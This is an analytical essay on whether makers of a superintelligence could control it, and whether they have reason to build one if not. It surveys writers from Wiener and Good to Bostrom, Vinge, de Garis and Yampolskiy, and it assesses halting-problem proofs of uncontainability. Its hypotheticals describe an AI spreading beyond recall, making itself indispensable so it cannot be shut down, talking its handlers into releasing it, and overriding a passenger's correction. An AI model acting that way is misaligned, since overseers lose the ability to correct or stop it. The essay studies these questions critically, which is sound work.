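# Whether the makers of superintelligent or posthuman successors could control them, and whether they have reason to build them if not

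## What is the argument, and what does control mean in it?

The argument from uncontrollability is that people have no rational case for building a successor far more capable than themselves if they could not control it. A successor here is any being made by people that is more powerful than they are. It might be a superintelligence, which is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might also be a posthuman, which is a descendant of humans or of human technology that technical change has altered so much that it is no longer human. Transhumanists, who think people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, have made versions of the argument, as have researchers and campaigners who now work on AI safety. Some critics think makers could keep control, while others accept that they could not but still see reasons to build successors.

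### The exchange

Both halves of the argument appeared within two days of each other in December 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that makers might control a superintelligence by programming the right values into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who was designing a self-improving AI, rejected the idea. He wrote that the forces involved were far too big "for any of us to divert" and compared them to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop.

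A poster who signed as Zenarchy (1998) replied that if the builders can't control their superintelligence, "it has no sane value for them", and asked why they rush to build it anyway. He didn't mean this as an objection, since he expected superintelligence to end wars and thought uncontrolled stupidity was the real danger. The next day another member, Billy Brown, raised the same question on engineering grounds. He said no group of humans would impose durable constraints on a self-modifying system as complex as a "seed AI" (a program that improves its own code), and asked why anyone would write one. Yudkowsky greeted the remark about constraints with "Hallelujah". He answered the question mainly by saying that someone would build such a system eventually and that nanotechnology might kill everyone first. Brown had proposed building a powerful tool instead, without a complete goal system or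 the ability to recode itself, but Yudkowsky doubted that a system without those features would be useful.

den Otter (1999), also on the list, drew the conclusion that Zenarchy and Brown had left as a question. He called the control of a posthuman questionable and said the rational course was not to create AIs that might become superintelligent. People should work on uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers, so that the first such beings would be themselves.

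Anthony Aguirre makes a present-day version of the argument in his paper *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025). He argues that AI will increasingly absorb its makers' power rather than add to it as a tool would, and that a race to build superintelligence is therefore "ultimately self-defeating". Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and promotes the Superintelligence Statement. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". More than 120,000 people signed it in a little over a month, according to the institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*.

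### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The makers could not control the successor.
2. Without control, they cannot justifiably expect it to serve any end they have.
3. Building a successor is rational only for makers who have such an expectation.

So the makers have no rational case for building it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is about what engineering can achieve. Premise 2 is about what makers could reasonably believe, given their evidence, about a being they do not control. Premise 3 is about practical reason, and it is the easiest to overlook because Zenarchy's remark about "sane value" combines it with premise 2. The phrase "any end they have" is deliberately broad. It covers den Otter's end, his own survival, as well as the welfare of strangers or the growth of knowledge. The conclusion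 is about whether makers have reason to build successors, not about whether they will. Zenarchy thought that people would build superintelligence whatever anyone argued.

"Could not" in premise 1 has a strong and a weak reading. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between calling something impossible because of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and calling it impossible because "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy tries to establish impossibility in the first, strong sense. The case against building now needs only the weak sense, because makers who know of no way to control a successor are in no better position when they switch it on than if no way existed. But a conclusion based on the weak reading no longer holds once somebody finds a method. The prohibition proposed in the Superintelligence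 Statement is similarly conditional, lasting until scientists agree that the work can go ahead controllably.

A harder problem is that "control" has to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. If it means obedience in one and a good outcome in the other, the conclusion doesn't follow. Writers in the field have not agreed on a meaning. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems. One requires that systems "remain strictly under human control". Another requires only an AI that "produces good outcomes when you run it", which a system could do without taking orders from anyone. His own version combines both requirements, since it is the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence.

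### How training shapes a system

Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its makers, or people generally, want. Makers of present AI systems can work on that match only indirectly, because they do not write the system's aims into its code. An ordinary program is a list of instructions, whereas an AI system, as Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human*, learns from data or experience. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. For a language model, a training program repeatedly feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It does this an enormous number of times. Later, people or automatic checkers score whole answers and finished tasks, and the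 training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, then test the system to find out what they have made, but two systems with different aims may do equally well in the tests.

That last difficulty matters to premise 2. Yampolskiy reports Worley's formal definition of alignment, under which a system is aligned with a human over a set of choices if its ranking of those choices agrees with the human's. Worley then added that the system must learn the human's values, and that the human "must know enough about" the system to believe that it shares them. A successor might be perfectly aligned by luck, but its makers would still have had no justified expectation that it would be when they built it.

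### Command, correction and shaping

Makers have control by command when the successor follows their current instructions. They have control by correction when they can stop, override or change it after it starts running. They have control by shaping when they influence its values before it runs, though they may be unable to command or correct it afterwards.

A laboratory might control a superintelligence by commanding it, correcting it or shaping what it cares about. Suppose the laboratory tells the system to cure malaria. The system does everything it is told, but it spreads to machines all over the world as it works, and when doctors discover that its field trials are harming people, nobody can call it back. The laboratory had command when it gave the order, but it lacks correction. Now suppose instead that the system never does anything useful about malaria, whatever anyone types, but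 engineers can switch it off, alter it and start again. They have correction without command. Finally, suppose the laboratory trained the system to care about sick people and then let it run where nobody can reach it. The system may cure malaria, or it may decide that clean water would save more lives and provide that instead. The laboratory shaped the system but has no other control over it.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) distinguishes control from comprehension and instruction. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, and instruction is conveying what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. The line between command and correction can look thin, because "stop" is itself an order. Critch and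 Krueger accept that pulling the plug can be counted as an instruction, but as a special case whose purpose is to override all the others.

Correcting a system requires more than an off switch. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the people responsible for the system must also be able to tell that something is going wrong early enough to act, and their method of halting or limiting it must work in practice. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. *Human Control* (2023) points out in its formal treatment of shutdown that a system could cause this situation while obeying every order, by making itself indispensable to the person who would otherwise switch it off. In the malaria case, a health ministry whose clinics all depend on the system could still shut it down but would be reluctant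 to do so.

If a successor is strong enough to defeat any off switch, its makers' ability to correct it starts to depend on how they shaped it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls corrigibility both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, because a corrigible superintelligence would accept constraints that it could overcome. It might accept them because it values them, in which case somebody must have given it that value. Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion from an older distinction between capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what a system can do, through closed environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires, while motivational control tries to make it not want to do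 harm. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary, and he thinks makers probably have to add motivational control at the design stage.

Members of the Extropians list also disputed whether shaping counts as control. Bostrom (1999) defended shaping by comparing it to what parents do when they impart values to their children. He argued that this wrongs no one, since parents are partly choosing which person will exist. He also argued that shaping would last, because a being with a fundamental value by definition does not want to change it, just as people don't try to abolish their survival instinct when they learn that it comes from evolution. Brown (1999) was unconvinced, writing that the more complex a mind becomes, the harder it is to predict how its moral principles will translate into actions. He also expected an intelligent being to revise those principles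 over time. Yudkowsky (1999) thought that choices change as intelligence grows, perhaps only "in the third decimal place", and called an absolutely constant goal system a chimera. He later moved much closer to Bostrom's view. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky holds that programmers should be able, "in principle and in difficult practice", to choose an AI's preferences and keep them stable while it improves itself.

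Bostrom's argument addresses only part of Brown's worry. It gives a reason why a successor would not set out to replace its deepest values. But the makers may still be unable to foresee what a far more capable mind will take those values to require, and in that case they have only weak control, even if every value they instilled survives.

### What the stopped car leaves out

Yampolskiy illustrates his own scale of control with a self-driving car. When a passenger says "Please stop the car!", the car's response depends on the type of control it is under.

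| Type of control | What the car does | What it goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The words, with some common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the next rest stop, guessing that the passenger wants a restroom | The intention behind the words |
| Delegated | Has already stopped, without any request, at a gym, because it believes a workout would do the passenger good | Its own view of the passenger's interests |

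Explicit and implicit control are forms of command. Aligned control is command that relies on shaping, since the car needs a good model of what its passenger wants. Under delegated control the passenger commands nothing, and Yampolskiy says the AI is in charge. He sees a dilemma in this scale. If people are in control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if an AI is in control, people are not, so neither arrangement offers both control and safety. Others have suggested a fifth arrangement, in which human and machine merge into one being. He is unconvinced by this too, because he expects the human part to become a bottleneck and drop out.

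The scale describes how a car responds to a single request, so it doesn't cover correction. A passenger at the rest stop might say that she felt ill and wanted the shoulder after all. A car under aligned control could comply, or it could refuse because it judged that it knew better, and the difference would matter a great deal to her. Yampolskiy's dilemma looks weaker once correction is considered, since a passenger can let the car drive and keep the power to take back control. Whether anyone could keep such a power over a superintelligence is a separate question.

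In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre sets a standard for meaningful control that centres on correction. It has five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. Goal modification, override and shutdown are powers to correct a system that is already running. Behavioural boundaries are limits on its conduct that hold whatever else it is doing. Comprehensibility supports the other four, because overseers who cannot tell what a system is doing do not know when to step in. A benevolent successor that nobody could override would fail this test, however well its makers had shaped it. Aguirre argues that a superintelligence on the current development path would not be under meaningful control because it would outpace its overseers, and by this standard his claim covers more than whether it would take orders.

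### Control by whom, and of what

All of these schemes treat "the makers" as a single party with a single thing to control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that much of the literature discusses loss of control without first defining control. Loss of control usually means that people can no longer correct or stop a system whose actions matter to them. Chin and colleagues instead propose that people are in control when they can choose goals and reliably reach them, where the goals are plausibly achievable but would not have come about anyway. For example, a farmer who commands his fields and has a great harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook.

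On this definition, control depends on who holds it and at what level. The laboratory that built the malaria system may be in control of it while the government, the patients and the rest of humanity are not. Yampolskiy says more bluntly that if a random user can control an AI, then you are not controlling it. People can also lose control of a lower-level goal and keep control of a higher one. A health ministry might lose all control over how the system designs drugs but still decide which diseases the country tackles, and see them tackled. The reverse can also happen. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can disrupt people's ability to set and reach their goals without gaining control of anything itself.

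Their framework also allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Some people hope for this. The forum post *What Success Might Look Like* describes a good outcome in which AI is present in every part of life, people "can no longer force it to do anything off-script", and a global institution manages the risks.

The three kinds of control therefore bear on the premises in different ways. Command bears on premise 1, that the makers could not control the successor. Showing that a superhuman being would take no orders supports that premise in one sense of "control", but leaves open what the makers may expect of the being. Correction bears on premises 1 and 2, because makers who can stop a successor need less confidence in its values before they start it. Shaping bears mainly on premise 2. Makers who could instil lasting values,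 and know they had done so, might expect a successor to serve their ends even if they could not make it do anything. A writer who counts shaping as control will apply the same facts to premise 1. Premise 3, that building a successor is rational only if the makers expect it to serve them, depends on what counts as a reason to build, not on any of the three kinds of control. Possible reasons include the fear that a rival will build first and the value that a successor's existence might have in itself.

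## What did early writers on machine successors assume about control?

In 1951, Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said the species would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He assumed that people could control the machines by correcting them, which works only if somebody recognises when to turn off the power and is still able to do so. Later writers doubted one or the other of these conditions, yet most of them favoured building the machines or accepted that people would.

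### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), doubted that operators would recognise when to turn a machine off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) he described programs that learned to play checkers. They scored possible moves by weighing factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time they stopped playing to review past games and find the weights that best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this they could beat the people who had programmed them, and Wiener concluded that the programmers no longer had fully effective control over them.

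Wiener granted that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they made, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not learn in time that he should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The argument depends only on machines acting faster than their operators can understand them, so it also applies to machines much less intelligent than people.

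Wiener also doubted that people could control intelligent machines by giving them orders. Slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought nobody could have both completely. The remaining option was to shape the machine's purpose in advance. Where people can't intervene once a machine is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If a country trained a machine for push-button war by having it play a war game, and the scoring didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener offered no method for getting the purpose right. He also made no case for building more capable machines, and called it naive to assume that rushing to use new powers is always better.

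I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued for building machine successors. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a machine able to design a better one would set off an "explosion", after which machines would take over all the problems of science. He thought the machines would determine whether utopia or extermination followed, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected engineers to train such a machine much as parents train a baby, by demonstration and reinforcement. He answered the objection that a machine without feelings can't have motives by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had them. He eventually wanted a single "oracle" under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.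 But if America and Russia built one each, he expected the two machines to confer by satellite and decide to join together, apparently without either government's approval.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes this to mean that people won't know how to control the machine until it tells them. If so, the condition is close to circular, because a machine that honestly tells people how to restrain it is already disposed to accept restraint. Its makers must give it that disposition before they can rely on commanding or correcting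 it.

Good later gave up hope of this. His former assistant gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written for an award he received in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his earlier paper should read "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over. The note gives no new reason to think that the machines could not be made docile.

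### Moravec and Vinge

The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children* because he regarded machine successors as humanity's offspring. Parents expect grown children to stop obeying them, so the comparison changes what counts as losing control. Moravec did expect obedience at first. His article *The Age of Robots* describes mass-produced general-purpose robots as "literal-minded slaves". The Foresight Institute's blog post *Mind Children*, named after the book, credits him with an influential early version of the idea that people should approach superhuman AI as parents do, by working out how to make AIs into good people and good societies. On that view, makers rely on shaping their successors. The comparison also suggests a reason to build them, because people often want children for the children's own sake and hope they will do better than their parents. But evolution has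 already equipped babies for affection and shame, while an engineer has to supply whatever serves the same purpose in a machine.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued against control in more detail in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, who had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or binding them with rules so that people could use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has a year to think for every half minute of the masters' time, and will eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. The masters could ignore all his advice, but then they would gain nothing by keeping him. The prisoner's mind is only a faster human one, whereas Vinge thought a strongly superhuman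 mind would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would ever reach a human insight.

Vinge had a different objection to rules. He thought a machine bound by rules strict enough to be safe would be clearly less able than an unbound one, so competition among people would favour the dangerous model. Competition wouldn't have this effect if every builder followed the same rules, but he didn't expect them to. He wrote that even if every government feared the outcome, a country that banned the machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

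Vinge thought that if superhuman intelligence was possible, it would come. He still believed that people could set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right ones might not be obvious. He wanted researchers to take amplifying human intelligence as seriously as AI. Intelligence could be amplified through better interfaces, teams of people and computers, and eventually direct links to the brain. He expected this to be easier than building a mind from scratch. It would also let people take part in what followed, and the best outcome he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors.

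Vernor Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was a clearly safer route to superintelligence, but he conceded that he hadn't. Amplifying individuals might create a sinister elite. Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Even a person who lived to become superhuman might feel little kinship with the person they had once been. These doubts also apply to den Otter's later plan to upload people first.

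### Bostrom's top goal

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shared Vinge's doubts about confinement. He thought the first superintelligence might have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with its main goal. Even on an isolated computer where it could communicate only by text, it might persuade its handlers to release it, and he cited an experiment by Yudkowsky as preliminary evidence. In his view, its makers' best hope was to make friendliness its top goal.

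Bostrom argued in 1999 that a being would not want to discard its fundamental values. In 2003 he limited the argument to a superintelligence with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Humans, with their competing drives, may have neither. He recommended building a superintelligence with both so that it would keep its top goal. Engineers who train neural networks can't simply follow this advice, because training gives them no direct way to install a top goal. A lasting goal also doesn't help if the makers choose the wrong one, since a superintelligence whose top goal was making paperclips would protect that goal too.

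His reasons for building include an end to disease and poverty, indefinitely long lives and greater human abilities. He also argues that superintelligence will probably arrive sooner or later, so people will have to take the gamble anyway. If it arrives before advanced nanotechnology, it can help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, but if it arrives afterwards, they have to survive both. He concludes that they should build it "with great care, as soon as possible". Here he treats the risk from superintelligence as the same whenever it comes. If another twenty years of work would make a friendly goal easier to specify, haste would raise the risk from superintelligence while lowering the risk from nanotechnology, and he doesn't compare the two.

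### De Garis and the artilect war

Readers usually credit the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, with the view that no purely technical strategy could control a greater intelligence. He was still hopeful. In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis recalls a BBC programme in which Kurzweil was the optimist and he was the pessimist. De Garis, who built artificial brains in Brussels and later at Xiamen University in China, predicted that the question of whether to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, would dominate world politics this century and lead to a war that killed billions.

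In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) starts by comparing the switching rates of a human brain and a machine the size of an asteroid. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 10<sup>4</sup> connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. The machine, if it stored one bit on each atom, could manage 10<sup>52</sup>, or 10<sup>36</sup> times as many. The comparison covers only switching rates, and de Garis concedes that speed and size don't automatically amount to intelligence, though he calls them prerequisites.

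De Garis's Cosmists, the people who want to build artilects, argue that artilects would be worth building. People live about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars, while artilects could travel through it and understand it. Building them would also satisfy the religious impulses of people who don't believe in traditional religions, and would make humanity the stepping stone to a higher form of being. The Cosmists also argue that nobody will stop the work, because curiosity is in human genes, artificial brains will become the world's largest industry, and neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry can risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers. De Garis's Cosmists don't claim that anyone could control an artilect.

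The Terrans, who oppose building artilects, fear that the machines will come to see people as pests and exterminate them. De Garis supports this fear by arguing that an artilect will be too complex to design by hand, since the brain alone has a quadrillion connections, so engineers will have to evolve it with a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm generates many candidate designs, keeps the ones that perform best in a test, varies and combines them, and repeats the cycle. The engineers choose the test but never work out the design, and de Garis concludes that the machine's behaviour will be too complex to predict.

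Unpredictability alone does not make a machine uncontrollable, because a machine can surprise its makers and still stop when they switch it off. De Garis's argument that artilects would be uncontrollable also depends on his claim that they would be overwhelmingly powerful. Still, his point about engineering applies to today's AI systems, which engineers also train rather than design by hand.

The Terrans are also horrified at the thought of their children turning into something alien. They accuse the Cosmists of selfishness, because an artilect that turned on its makers would kill everyone else too. They say they must act soon, before artilects become too strong to fight. De Garis has them conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is justified if it saves billions of people. His forecast of billions of deaths rests on very little evidence, since he extrapolates it from the death tolls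 of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million).

The third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. They would rather be gods than watch others build them, and some argue that the quarrel would disappear if everybody became a cyborg. The Terrans reject this because they see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, since the added machinery would far outstrip the brain it was attached to. De Garis expects the growing number of cyborgs to make the Terrans attack sooner.

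At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though highly advanced ones might choose to exterminate it. He reports that support ranged from about 40% to 60%. These informal votes can't show what the wider public thinks, because the voters had chosen to attend and had just heard his case, and he doesn't say how many people voted or at how many talks. They do suggest that many people were still willing to build artilects after hearing about the danger.

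De Garis was torn, and in 2001 he called himself both a Cosmist and a Terran. He wrote that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, so failing to create it would be a greater tragedy than the extinction of humanity. He admitted that this sounded monstrous. But he had estimated only computing power, and he gave no argument that a being's worth rises with it. He said he was raising the alarm so that humanity could stop artilects if it chose to. Yet he thought their rise was probably inevitable, and he opposed halting work on artificial brains for the next thirty years or so because they would be so useful.

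### Could rival minds restrain one another?

The science-fiction writer David Brin suggested that superhuman minds might keep one another in check. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute's blogger, he argues that every mind has delusions it can't correct alone, and that the great achievement of the Enlightenment was to make people answer to one another, which he calls reciprocal accountability. The most reassuring future, he says, would be one in which ordinary humans saw many different "mega minds" competing under civil rules and holding each other to account. He adds in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* that this would take a diversity of designs, fair competition and a generally open environment. Brin puts little trust in built-in rules, arguing in *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence* that neither sermons nor "laws of robotics" worked well until people had practical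 means of holding the powerful to account.

Michael Anissimov replied on his own blog that Brin was treating AIs too much like people. Many possible minds, he argued, would not care at all about an invitation to join a society. Humans care because their ancestors evolved in social groups for millions of years, and an AI would have no such motive unless its programmers studied the problem intensely and built it in. The Foresight blogger agreed but doubted that this mattered much. He wrote that nobody was relying on AIs to be grateful, because the advantages of belonging to civilization would make joining their only rational choice.

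Brin's reply relies on self-interest instead of affection, and self-interest keeps a mind honest only while its rivals are strong enough to punish cheating. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals, and Good expected the first two to merge. Either way, no rival would be left to hold the remaining mind to account. Even if several minds did keep one another in check, the arrangement would mainly protect those minds. In Brin's own account of history, serfs, slaves and subjects became safer once they had the tools of accountability themselves. Humans who could only look up at the mega minds would have no such tools, and the mega minds might deal fairly with one another while taking everything people had. Brin's proposal is a form of control by correction in which the successors would correct one another.

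### What took the place of command

Among the writers who gave up on giving orders, Wiener and Bostrom relied most clearly on shaping a successor's purpose, and so did Good until he lost hope. Shaping bears on premise 2 of the argument from uncontrollability, that makers without control can't justifiably expect a successor to serve their ends. None of the three showed how makers could know they had given a successor the right purpose. The Cosmists appeal instead to the worth of the successors themselves. If that worth is a reason to build them, premise 3 is false, because the makers would have a reason even if they expected nothing for themselves.

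The argument from inevitability is weaker than its supporters think. The forecast that somebody will build a successor doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to help. The Terrans could accept everything the Cosmists say about industry and defence ministries and conclude that they must attack sooner. Bostrom made the forecast part of a reason to help by adding that an early and careful project would lower the total risk.

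| Author | Kind of control assumed | Reason for building |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Shaping, because operators may be too slow to correct | None given |
| Good, to 1965 | Shaping, with command and correction depending on it | Human survival and rapid progress in science |
| Good, 1998 | None | None; competition makes it unavoidable |
| Moravec | Command at first, then shaping | Successors are humanity's offspring |
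| Vinge | Some shaping, through initial conditions | It will come if it can, and humans might become the successors |
| Bostrom | Shaping, through the top goal | Great benefits, and less total risk if someone will build anyway |
| De Garis's Cosmists | None | The worth of artilects, and inevitability |

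## Has anyone proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Wiener, Good and Vinge gave practical reasons to doubt that people could control a superhuman machine, but none claimed a proof. Several later writers have claimed one. Premise 1 of the argument from uncontrollability says that the makers could not control the successor. If a proof succeeded, that premise would be true in its strong sense, and no later invention could overturn it. Most of the attempts borrow from two results about computer programs, the halting problem and Rice's theorem.

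### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program would stop. The answer is easy for a program that adds two numbers, which stops almost at once, or one that prints the same word again and again, which never stops. It is harder for a program that works through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Watching it run may not settle the matter, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

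Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual textbook proof supposes that such a procedure exists and builds it into a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore loops if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will loop. The procedure is wrong either way, so no procedure is right about every program.

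In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost everything else a program might do. He proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, nobody can write a tool that decides, for every password checker, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's description. A procedure can decide whether a description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Safety depends on what a program does, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

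### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. The argument, which had circulated in a 2016 preprint, has a short proof at its core.

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people.
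2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone while it is cut off, so HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If it reports harm, T halts. If it reports no harm, T runs for ever.
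5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing showed that nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Suppose T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. HaltHarm is then dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so a safety inspector would have to settle the conjecture. The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to harm. If HaltHarm played a tune instead of causing harm, the same steps would prove that no procedure can determine which programs play the tune.

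Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, takes the state of the world as input, and has at least one harmful action available. They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and "allows it otherwise". They conclude that no such strategy can work, because no procedure can always tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

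But a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to run any program. A laptop can do it, within the limits of its memory, and so can a clerk. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. By this reasoning, nobody could contain a laptop or a clerk either. They similarly point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people confidently use their phones every day. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, especially one that keeps learning. That doubt is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it, because it applies equally to phones.

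### Checking one program

Even when no procedure can answer a question for all programs, people may still be able to answer it for a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the busy beaver, the program that writes the most symbols before stopping among halting programs with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the record for five states belonged to a program that ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining cases and proved that the record holder was the five-state busy beaver. As Alfonseca and colleagues note, undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from solving the problem for a given size, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the size grows.

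The makers of a successor would have an advantage over the busy beaver hunters, because they could choose a program that is easy to prove things about. Engineers already do this in formal verification, where they prove mathematically that a program, such as one for train scheduling, meets its specification. Even Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that a program that plays only tic-tac-toe can be fully controllable. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would have to take in far too much of the world. They may well be right. Even writing "harms nobody" as a specification would be hard, and present AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to prove anything about. But these are engineering difficulties and don't follow from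 the halting problem.

A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Suppose it approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety within an hour, and otherwise reports "unknown", which the makers treat as a refusal. If its proofs are sound and the specification is right, it never lets a harmful program through. This doesn't conflict with any theorem, because the checker also refuses some harmless programs. It drops the requirement that Alfonseca and colleagues express as "allows it otherwise". Programmers already accept this limitation when they use a compiler that rejects some programs that would have run correctly. Whether it is acceptable for a successor depends on how many useful programs would pass, since a checker that refused everything would be safe but would leave the makers without a successor.

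### Machines built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that makers guarantee alignment by building the system from operations already proved to be aligned, instead of testing a finished model. They also want the system to always reach a final state in a finite number of steps.

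Halting removes one obstacle but doesn't make a system safe, because a program can do harm and then stop. If a system always halts and can receive only finitely many inputs, its makers could in principle run it on every input and check the results. In practice there are far too many to test, since an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, can take some 10<sup>301</sup> different values. The makers would need proofs that cover many inputs at once, so most of the benefit comes from the proved operations, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence from them.

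Gumbau Mezquita replies that the restriction helps only with one fixed system at a time. He relies on a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, who showed in 1950 that no procedure can list every statement of basic logic that is true in all finite structures. Given enough time, a checker could examine a single finite machine, but it could not certify every safety claim that holds for all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this matters because a general AI would rewrite itself, and its makers don't know which machine it will become. He argues from Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide for every system whether its next rewrite will keep it safe. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. Using a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, since it would need a supervisor of its own.

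His conclusion about lasting certificates is too strong. Makers could accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, which can be checked mechanically. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, among several that he says must sacrifice the generality of self-modification, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. A system under such a rule could keep changing, but it would have to forgo improvements that it couldn't prove safe, and rivals without the rule might overtake it.

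### An order to disobey

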